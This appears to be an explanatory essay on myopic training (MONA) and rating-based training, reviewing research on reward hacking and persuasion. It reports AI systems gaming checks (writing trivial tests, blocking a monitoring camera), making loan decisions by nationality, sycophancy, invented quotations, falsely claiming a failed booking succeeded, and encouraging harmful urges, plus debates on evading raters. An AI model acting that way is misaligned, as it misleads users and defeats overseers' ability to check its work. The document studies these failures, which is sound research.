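A developer could collect approval scores and still train a system to maximize their total over a long task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly a similar combination can turn out. The paper distinguishes reward, which measures how good a situation is in itself, from value, which measures how much reward to expect from that point on. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A system that learns only from the choice can't tell whether the vegetables are an end or a means. Approval that takes the future into account resembles value because it gives credit for progress.

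The main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state has a reward of 0, and moving out of it rarely succeeds. A successful move leads to the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. Moving again leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then the system returns to the common state. The best policy always tries to move, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, losing 1 at every step.

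If M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose that whoever sets the rewards gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1, because getting there is a sign of progress. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while a round trip earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. A system that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

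Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, even a slight one, has this effect in their example once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also prove that learning rewards from people's choices can produce complete mixing. This happens when people compare single moves by what they expect to follow, but the learning method assumes they are comparing immediate rewards. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant. They point to a 2018 experiment in which a system trained on learned rewards played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learned reward was high near the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

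Marklund and colleagues don't consider one-step training, but their example extends to it easily. Suppose a system chooses each action only by the score of the state that action leads to. The table gives the scores under three schemes, with value measured relative to the long-run average.

| State | True reward | Reward with a small bonus for progress | Value used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
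| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | 95.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | 97.1 |

With the small bonus, the one-step system leaves the common state for a chance at 5, then leaves the instrumental goal because 100 is more than 5. It also makes both moves when value is used as reward. The long-run system stays at the instrumental goal under both schemes, because it collects the score for being close to the goal again at every step. With the true reward alone, the one-step system would never leave the common state, since its next step could only bring −1. It needs a score that accounts for later rewards, unlike the long-run system, which already adds them up.

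The one-step system also has a weakness, because a small error in approval can do serious damage. In the last column, only 2 points separate the instrumental goal from the terminal goal. If the rater overestimated the instrumental goal by 3, the system would stay there and earn the worst possible average. Shah would presumably answer, as he did about the boat, that a person who watched the system stay put would stop approving. That answer works when the rater can see that the system is achieving nothing.

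In theory, there is another remedy besides a short horizon. A 2024 paper by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, considers scoring each action by how far it falls short of the best available action. With these scores, the best long-run policy stays best even if training adds them up. But when the scores only approximated this measure, systems trained on their total did poorly.

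### How MONA works

MONA trains a system to maximize rᴵ + rᴬ, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of the current step. The approval replaces the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add up.

Training runs the system through a whole task, then splits the record into single steps and gives each step its immediate reward and an approval score. It updates the system on each step as if that step were a complete task, so a success at step five adds nothing to step one's reward. Step one earns credit for contributing to that success only if the overseer judged it useful.

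The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise allow it to come from many sources, including human scores, a model trained on human preferences and a slow investigation by a research team. The scoring happens during training, so it can take much longer than answering a user would.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA works even when the overseer has never thought of the trick a system might try. Writing poor tests or blocking a sensor earns no extra approval from an overseer who doesn't know what it is for, because it looks pointless. Ordinary training rewards the same step whenever it leads to a high score later, whether or not anybody understands why. This is also why MONA removes the control incentive on later states (Theorem 3.1).

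If the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA training finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the reward that some human expert would go on to collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimization. They show that a one-step horizon does not by itself prevent competent work on long tasks, because the overseer's foresight can substitute for the system's own planning.

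### Writing the tests that will judge the code

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code and was rewarded according to how many of those tests the code passed. The tests are like the distrust of garages, because the first step sets the standard for rating the second.

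A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each set of tests from 0 to 1. It was told to judge whether the tests were valid and correct, not whether they covered the problem. The score for the code counted ten times as much and lost 0.002 for each character of length. The researchers told the model being trained that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to show any improvement. They trained on 649 problems and held out 500 for evaluation. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each with the same scoring, so the two methods differed only in whether the tests also received credit for the code.

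Ordinary training produced higher measured reward but worse programs. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that it never saw, and its code for the sorting problem sorted the list.

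On his podcast, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's core contributors, why the MONA model in this experiment didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater who cared only about correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that the model rating the tests probably also favored fuller ones. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, though he thinks that even then nothing would have pushed the model toward trivial tests. The experiment therefore shows that MONA doesn't reward bad tests for making the next step easier. Whether the model writes good tests depends on its starting habits and on the rater's taste, as in the example where the driver found the warning about garages beside the point.

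### Blocking the camera

The second experiment used a small grid in which a simulated agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get both boxes in and score nearly twice as much. The true score, which the agent never sees, gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

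Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the true reward a well-behaved agent could still expect from each position, then added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. They varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account, from 1, which is MONA, to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without any blocking.

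Another variant removed the approval altogether. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the intended design, in which the short horizon discourages the scheme and the approval makes the agent competent.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network and a standard training algorithm, running each method ten times. On average, MONA agents settled on the desired behavior, while ordinarily trained agents learned to block the camera. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and in all three runs the agent learned to stop blocking it. This is stronger evidence than training an agent that never blocks the camera, because that agent might never have tried it.

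The experiment calculated approval using knowledge of the right behavior that no real rater has. The noise tests deal with only part of this problem, because random noise imitates a careless overseer but not one the agent has misled, whose errors would all be in the same direction.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to assess invented loan applications, with five runs of each method. Ordinary training produced decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, which the designers did not want, while MONA did not. In a fourth test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of cooperating but settled into normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training setup. Training may not settle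 on a scheme even when a long horizon makes it profitable, so the absence of schemes under MONA is stronger evidence that MONA prevents them where ordinary training produces them.

### What MONA leaves in place

None of these experiments tests whether a rater can resist a persuasive answer. MONA does not solve sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with methods that improve the rater's judgment. Single-step hacks also appeared in their programming task, where the model sometimes wrote code that recognized the inputs in its tests and returned the expected outputs without solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA was not designed to prevent it.

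MONA may also make systems less capable. Almost by definition, a MONA system earns less measured reward than one trained to maximize total reward. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have taught such a move, because no overseer would have seen its point in advance. Lindner is more hopeful about what MONA could achieve overall. He told Filan that he often recognizes a good research proposal he would never have thought of, so a system trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for today's systems and recommend better monitoring first.

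The case for accepting single-step hacks is that people can detect and prevent them more easily than schemes spread over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on designers keeping each step small enough to evaluate. Lindner told Filan that a system has fewer ways to trick a rater in one step than in ten. He added that a long series of steps can lead into situations people don't understand, where they may trust the measured reward more than their own sense of what is going on.

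Both reasons compare one answer with a longer plan. An annotator who misses the gravel road in one answer would probably miss more across twenty, so the comparison may well be right. But in the worn-pads example, an honest answer outscores a confident false one only if the annotator catches at least a quarter of the errors. Even if a single answer is easier to check than a long plan, the annotator may still catch fewer than that.

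## The case that far-sighted ratings undo part of the limit

Someone who scores the first step of a long task has to predict how useful that step will be later. MONA relies on this foresight because a system trained on one step at a time gets no other credit for later results. Richard Ngo, Shah's opponent in the 2020 exchange, argued that the foresight brings back much of the danger that the short horizon was meant to remove. He thinks that if raters can forecast well enough to train a useful system, their ratings will usually reward the system's manipulation too.

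### What the rater has to foresee

Ngo's first objection is that one-step training demands more of the rater. Suppose a system sends an email on someone's behalf. In long-run training, the rater can give the email 0 and reward the system once the reply shows how it was received, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In one-step training, the rater has to score the email before anyone has replied. To train the Go program AlphaGo, its developers needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo thinks that if they had needed to understand the merits of each move first, AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later. He concludes that one-step training needs a rater more capable than the system, perhaps by a wide margin.

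His safety argument uses the example of a system that learns to write bestselling novels. The developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, assuming that a single paragraph can't manipulate anyone. The system plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favor of AI. The rater reads the opening paragraph and, to judge how promising it is, predicts the rest of the book. An accurate prediction includes the propaganda, which makes the rater a little more favorable to AI, so the opening gets a slightly higher score before any propaganda has been written. The update then strengthens the planning that produced that opening, including the plan to manipulate.

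Ngo argues that the rater can't just mark the book down for containing propaganda without imagining the propaganda in detail, because the rater would have to think through its effect on readers to know whether it would help the book sell. A rater who could tell in advance which passages would be manipulative would also have had little need for a short horizon.

*Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay co-written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, treats the example as a trade-off. A rater who sees the propaganda may be persuaded by it, but a rater who doesn't see it is worse at predicting how the novel will do. If raters disapprove whenever they are unsure, the system learns to take only steps with immediate benefits that are easy to explain.

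A forecast might also be too rough to reproduce the propaganda but still good enough for the rater to judge the plot. Ngo considers this possible but unlikely, because engineering depends on exact details even more than persuasion does. To reward a system for making the right bolt for a rocket, the rater must foresee months ahead that the rocket will need that bolt. Ngo expects that anyone who can do this could also foresee a persuasive passage.

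The rocket comparison is less convincing for the novel. An editor can judge an opening chapter using a one-page outline, and an outline that mentions a pro-AI speech in chapter nine has little of the speech's persuasive force. Ngo's argument is strongest when a plan's usefulness depends on the same details that make it persuasive. It is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

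A far-sighted rating can also go wrong when the forecast persuades no one. In the two-answer example, planting distrust of garages earned 0.60 on Monday and 0.95 on Friday, while plain answers earned 0.75 each time. If Monday's rater adds the rating they expect on Friday, planting distrust earns 1.55 against 1.50 for plain answers, and a one-step system learns to plant it. If the rater instead predicts whether the driver's brakes will get fixed, the warning about garages earns nothing extra. MONA can find the best policy for a whole task, but when the reward is flawed, the best policy exploits the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the camera experiment by calculating approval from the true score instead of the score that rewards blocking the camera.

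### Turning approval into a long-run reward

Ngo also gives a formula to show that a short horizon makes less difference than it seems. Let M(s, a) be the rater's approval of action a in situation s. A one-step system chooses the action with the highest M. A long-run system chooses the action with the highest Q, where Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

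Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. (If chance affects what follows, the right-hand side is an average.) Putting M in place of Q and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

A system that maximizes the long-run total of this reward ranks its actions exactly as M does. So for any approval function, some long-run reward favors the same behavior.

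For the driver's two questions, let γ = 1 and let M be the driver's ratings. Friday's answer is the last, so its reward is just its rating.

| Monday's answer | Monday's reward | Friday's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plants distrust | 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The subtraction lowers the rating of Monday's answer in advance by whatever that answer would gain on Friday. The totals therefore equal Monday's original ratings, so the long-run system answers plainly too.

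Ngo takes this to mean that the short horizon is not what makes training safe. If approval depends on distant effects, a one-step system does best by thinking about them, as a long-run system would. He expects that developers who could calculate such an approval could also calculate a nearly equivalent reward.

The researcher Alex Turner objected that a rule giving every action a random score also matches some long-run reward, yet nobody expects a system that follows random scores to seek power. Turner argued that most reward functions favor gaining power, whereas most rules for scoring individual actions don't. We therefore can't use the formula to predict what kind of behavior people's approval will favor. Shah added the practical objection that once a rater has said which step was good, turning that judgment into a long-run reward discards it and makes the system rediscover it.

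Ngo says the equivalence holds only if the system can't influence the training process. Suppose the developers fix the subtraction beforehand, assuming Friday's rating will be 0.75 whatever happens on Monday. Planting distrust then earns a total of 0.60 − 0.75 + 0.95 = 0.80, and a plain answer earns 0.75. The long-run system now plants distrust, while the one-step system still compares 0.60 with 0.75 and answers plainly. So the short horizon makes a difference when a system can change its rater's beliefs in ways the developers didn't foresee.

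Ngo accepts that the two kinds of training can differ in this way, but he doubts that it matters much for tampering with the training software. A system is unlikely to discover how to tamper by chance, so one that does tamper probably already had that goal. He is less confident about manipulating people, which a system can do in many ways, with small successes leading to larger ones. He responds to that concern with the novel example, in which a one-step system also learns to manipulate.

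### Where this leaves systems that only answer questions

Ngo restricts his argument to systems that act in the world and sets aside those that learn only to produce language. He also says it applies less to systems that propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. Yet his novelist produces only text, so it seems more useful to distinguish systems by whether the rater has to predict what they themselves will produce later.

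The answer about brakes is complete, so the rater's predictions can't bring in manipulation from later paragraphs. A question about how to secure the climate in 100 years does require the rater to look ahead, but mostly at what people would do with the advice. Misleading advice can distort that prediction through the text in front of the rater, and a one-answer horizon doesn't prevent this distortion.

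Ngo's argument applies more directly when a job is spread over many answers. In a research project, one answer might propose an experiment and another, a month later, might interpret the results. The rater of the proposal has to predict how the system will interpret them, and an accurate prediction may include a misleading interpretation that the rater finds convincing. So for question-answering systems, his argument weakens the protection on long jobs but leaves it mostly intact for separate questions.

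### Judging a step without predicting its results

In the 2020 exchange, Ngo argued that a system trained to collect berries has the same reasons to gather resources and avoid interference whether it earns reward for each berry or approval for whatever the rater expects to produce berries. Shah replied that a rater who saw the system trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that a person assigning long-run rewards could also penalize the attempt if they noticed it. Shah then relied on his point about the boat race, that people judge actions better than they assign rewards.

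Turner's example was a system that maximizes a reward for "Turner has a fun day". Since any definition of a fun day would be imperfect, he expected such a system to take over the world without giving him much fun. A system that maximized his approval of each action would take over only if he separately approved each of a long series of steps. Ngo disagreed that the judgments would be separate, because the rater asks the same question about every step. Turner later said he had been thinking of how the trained system reasons, whereas Ngo was discussing how developers train it.

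The chance that a multi-step scheme gets past the rater depends heavily on whether the rater's mistakes are independent. A ten-step scheme might succeed only if the rater wrongly approves every step. If the rater makes such a mistake one time in ten, independently at each step, the scheme gets through one time in ten billion. But if one false belief causes all ten mistakes, and the rater holds that belief one time in ten, the scheme gets through one time in ten. Persuasion tends to produce this second kind of error.

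Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge a step by anything other than its consequences. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. He noted that most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and that they don't usually reach that view by adding up outcomes. Ngo thinks people naturally judge by outcomes and that rating a new strategy requires this. He allowed that raters might reward good reasoning steps for their own sake, but expected this to be very hard.

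Shah conceded that a rater would probably have to focus on consequences when training a system more intelligent than the rater. He expects raters to avoid this position with AI help, such as iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, or debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Ngo had also been assuming a rater more intelligent than the system, and he thought the answer would depend on what happens inside amplification.

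Shah's argument fits answers to ordinary questions well. A rater can check whether an answer accounts for the gravel road, or whether looking at the pads would distinguish worn pads from a stone, without predicting what the driver will do next. A rater can make fewer such checks on a step in a project nobody has tried before.

### Waiting for the results

A rater could also avoid forecasting by waiting. Early in the exchange, Shah suggested letting the system finish a task and then approving or disapproving each step in light of what happened. Ngo, who calls this "semi-myopia", objected that a series of steps might fool the rater into thinking the final result was excellent. The rater would then approve every step that led there, so those steps would be rewarded just as they would be in long-run training. Shah agreed that raters who worry about manipulation over a certain number of steps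 shouldn't wait that many steps before scoring. Under MONA, the rater can't use actual outcomes at all.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without this rule, using their invented loan applications. The model first rewrites an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In the data they built, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, deciding by cash flow earns 0.4 on average, and deciding by nationality earns 1.

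In the runs where MONA's decisions ignored nationality, another model had scored the rewritten text. The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. They had a frozen model, which training no longer changed, make the loan decision from the rewritten text, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting step. Training still optimized each step separately, but the unwanted behavior returned. The system's decisions changed when the researchers altered only the nationality on an application. It had learned to write texts that led the frozen model to the decisions that nationality predicted.

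Using a frozen model removes any reason for the system to cooperate with its own later self, but the system can still learn how the frozen model reacts and write accordingly. A human reader who acts on a text is in a similar position to the frozen model, although this experiment involved only models.

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, which the table gives roughly from safest to least safe.

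| Source of the approval | What training may reward |
|---|---|
| The rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps that would help the rater, which limits the system |
| The rater predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues | Steps whose usefulness the rater can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, advises the rater | Also schemes that the forecaster foresees and the rater doesn't understand |
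| The rater finishes the task, in a simulation or for real, and scores the result | Also schemes that the system can nudge the rater into completing |
| The system finishes the task in a simulation | Most of what long-run training would reward |
| The system finishes the task for real, and the rater scores each step by the outcome | Everything that long-run training would reward |

The prediction market comes closest to the problem Ngo worries about. In the loan task, traders might notice that a rewritten application revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The rater would then approve the text without knowing why it would do well. Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in the table for their main experiments and expect it to be right in many cases, but they leave open which method best balances safety against lost capability.

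Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a highly powerful system could still exploit approval, but argues that short-horizon training gives it much less room to do so. It also suggests that people might be able to give high-quality approval even to systems more capable than they are.

In March 2026 Heath, an independent researcher, tried replacing the ideal approval in the camera experiment with a learned one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, he trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. His paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, whereas the paper by Farquhar and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a machine learning conference.

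In the MONA researchers' released results, ordinary training led to camera-blocking 91.5% of the time. MONA with ideal approval never led to it and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his settings had only one run. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. He did not test approval based on finished tasks, so his results don't bear on the problem that appeared in the loan experiment.

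### Selection across many training runs

An outer loop that trains several versions of a system and keeps the best can also bring back long-range influence, even when no rater looks ahead. Krueger and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates gets 0, so an outer loop that ranks learners after several rounds copies the cooperators. Larger groups of learners and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

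In a second test, the learners had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. The best prediction was always zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners without an outer loop predicted honestly. When an outer loop had many learners to choose from, they often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the next round easier. A question-answering system would be doing roughly the same thing if it gave a worse answer today to make its user easier to please tomorrow.

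Cooperation sometimes appeared even when selection happened after every round, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected it arose because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in a good position when its reward arrives. To check this, they trained a different kind of learner with a discount of 0 and no outer loop. It estimated the average reward for each action and usually took the one with the higher estimate. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

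A question-answering system could pick up a similar correlation from returning users. If its habit of flattery has already made some users generous, they will rate flattering answers highly even when the flattery doesn't raise the current rating. Drawing each training request at random, as InstructGPT's developers did, breaks this link, but training on thumbs-up ratings from people who use the system every day may not.

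Hubinger describes a version of the problem in which the system reasons deliberately. It can press a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A system that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if it expects its earlier selves to have reasoned as it does, it may conclude that it will score 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. It may then refrain, though it still cares only about the present episode. This is a conjecture about how a future system might think, and the learners in the 2020 experiments did no such reasoning.

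Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles changed what users liked and which users stayed. Over 20 trials, adding the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that articles influence people, so it shows only how selection can exploit that influence.

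In the driver's example, a system that plants distrust averages 0.775 over the two answers, and a plain one averages 0.75. A developer who trained ten versions on one answer at a time, then kept the one with the best ratings over a month, would favor any version that happened to plant distrust. One-answer training makes such a version less likely, because planting distrust loses 0.15 on Monday. The outer loop in the experiments also selected unusually strongly, since it copied the winners' internal numbers many times in a single training run. A developer who chooses among a few finished versions a few times a year selects much more weakly, though the effects can add up if each new version starts from the last winner.

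## What models trained on answer ratings learn to do

The brake-pad examples used invented ratings, so they can't show whether real raters reward persuasion often enough for a system to learn it. If raters do, training on ratings of single answers should lead people to approve of more answers even though no more are correct, and to accept the system's wrong answers more often than they did before training. Higher approval alone is weak evidence of this, because better answers would also raise approval.

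As a control, researchers can repeat the same training but reward correctness instead of approval. If people accept just as many wrong answers afterwards, the ratings are not the cause.

### Three minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this experiment with human raters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model got a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all the puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

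For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). In both tasks, each output received its own score, so the training had a one-answer horizon.

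People then judged the outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
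|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training, so they were not putting in less effort.

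Raters' comments suggest how the outputs changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which revealed its mistake. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and backed it with invented quotations and statistics that raters found convincing. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to read them and relied on a few tests, which the programs tended to pass.

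One would expect this decline in the catch rate if training removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. In the Chatbot Arena case, raters declined to accept 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% afterwards. The latter figure is not far above the 25% at which the confident false answer started to win in the invented example.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than under the original rewards. The reading model's arguments became less convincing because this training did not reward good explanations. So reinforcement learning by itself did not make the outputs misleading.

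### Whether the rater could see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious weakness in the reading results when they tried to build on the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that both reward models were trained without the story. These models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

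A model in that position can only guess. In the critics' reruns, it learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The task also required the model to choose an answer and defend it, so it couldn't be rewarded for admitting that the excerpt didn't answer the question. Training then improved the model's argument, since nothing else could be improved.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could read the full story and reasoned in writing before answering. They also gave the story to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In their rerun of the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and gave the model in training only part of it, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy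 fell.

They did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three setups. For the programs, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suspect, but did not test, that this encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

According to the critics, the original researchers said they left out the story deliberately, because people with little time can't check long documents either. Much real rating does work this way. Someone may score a summary of a long contract without opening the contract, just as the reward model scores answers without seeing the story. But this is a weaker reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer, since an assistant normally receives the document it is asked about.

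Both sides agree that raters accepted more wrong answers after training, but they disagree about why. The corrected run suggests the reason was how little the reward model could check. When the story was provided, the same kind of training made the answers more accurate. This fits the argument from catch rates better than it fits the claim that rating answers produces persuasion wherever developers use it. It also means the figures in the table are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an assistant that has the relevant information.

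### What raters rewarded before anyone trained on it

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the ratings themselves, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared while Anthropic was collecting training data. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

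No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but GPT-4 did the labeling, so "truthful" here means that GPT-4 judged the answer truthful.

Optimization can magnify even a six-point preference. Suppose that people choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, other things being equal. A reward model that learns this exactly will score that answer 0.24 higher, the gap that corresponds to a 56% chance under the formula for comparing scores. With a penalty on drift like InstructGPT's, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an invented value, the odds increase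 elevenfold, and a system that started out giving the agreeable answer half the time ends up giving it 92% of the time. If β is 1, it ends up giving it only 56% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of the same process, in which a reward model learns from comparisons to favor agreement and training then amplifies that tendency. But an answer that agrees with a false belief also loses points for being untrue, so the calculation above is a worst case. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also sampled many answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This produced less truthful answers than doing the same with a version of the same preference model prompted with a user asking for the truth. Both people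 and preference models usually chose a truthful correction over a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake, but not always.

Models can also please raters in ways other than agreeing with them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) or wordy. They also cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others, in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes produced longer but worse answers.

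Where raters score overall quality, they may simply like long, confident answers, which is often offered as a rival explanation for results like these. But in the reading and programming tasks, raters had to judge whether an output was correct, and they earned more when they were right. If a confident tone or a long argument changed their verdicts, it raised their belief in wrong answers, which is persuasion as defined here.

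*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked for misleading language instead of wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies earned the top rating of 5, a reported 48% increase. In a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, vague wording, claims without evidence, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) also became more common. A count of false statements would miss paltering, so an assistant can become more misleading without becoming less accurate.

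### Users who reward bad advice

Users' messages contain opinions, hopes and personal details, which give the assistant more to work with than an annotator does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what training on users' ratings might do. They used simulated users, since training on real people's reactions to harmful advice would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

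The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training and gave almost no harmful replies. In each round, it talked to simulated users played by another language model, which rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

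The length of the rated exchange differed between the four settings, and this matters for how the results bear on a one-answer horizon.

| Setting | Replies that the reward covered | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | One | To encourage the urge |
| A user asks a political question with an evident slant | One | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
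| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Up to two, pooled | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Up to two, pooled | To leave out the drawbacks |

In the therapy and political settings, training considered only the rating of the current answer, and the model still learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the trained model called the plan clever. In the booking setting, a lie could earn a good rating immediately because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. Only the last setting depended on later ratings, because simulated users who went ahead with the harmful act enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

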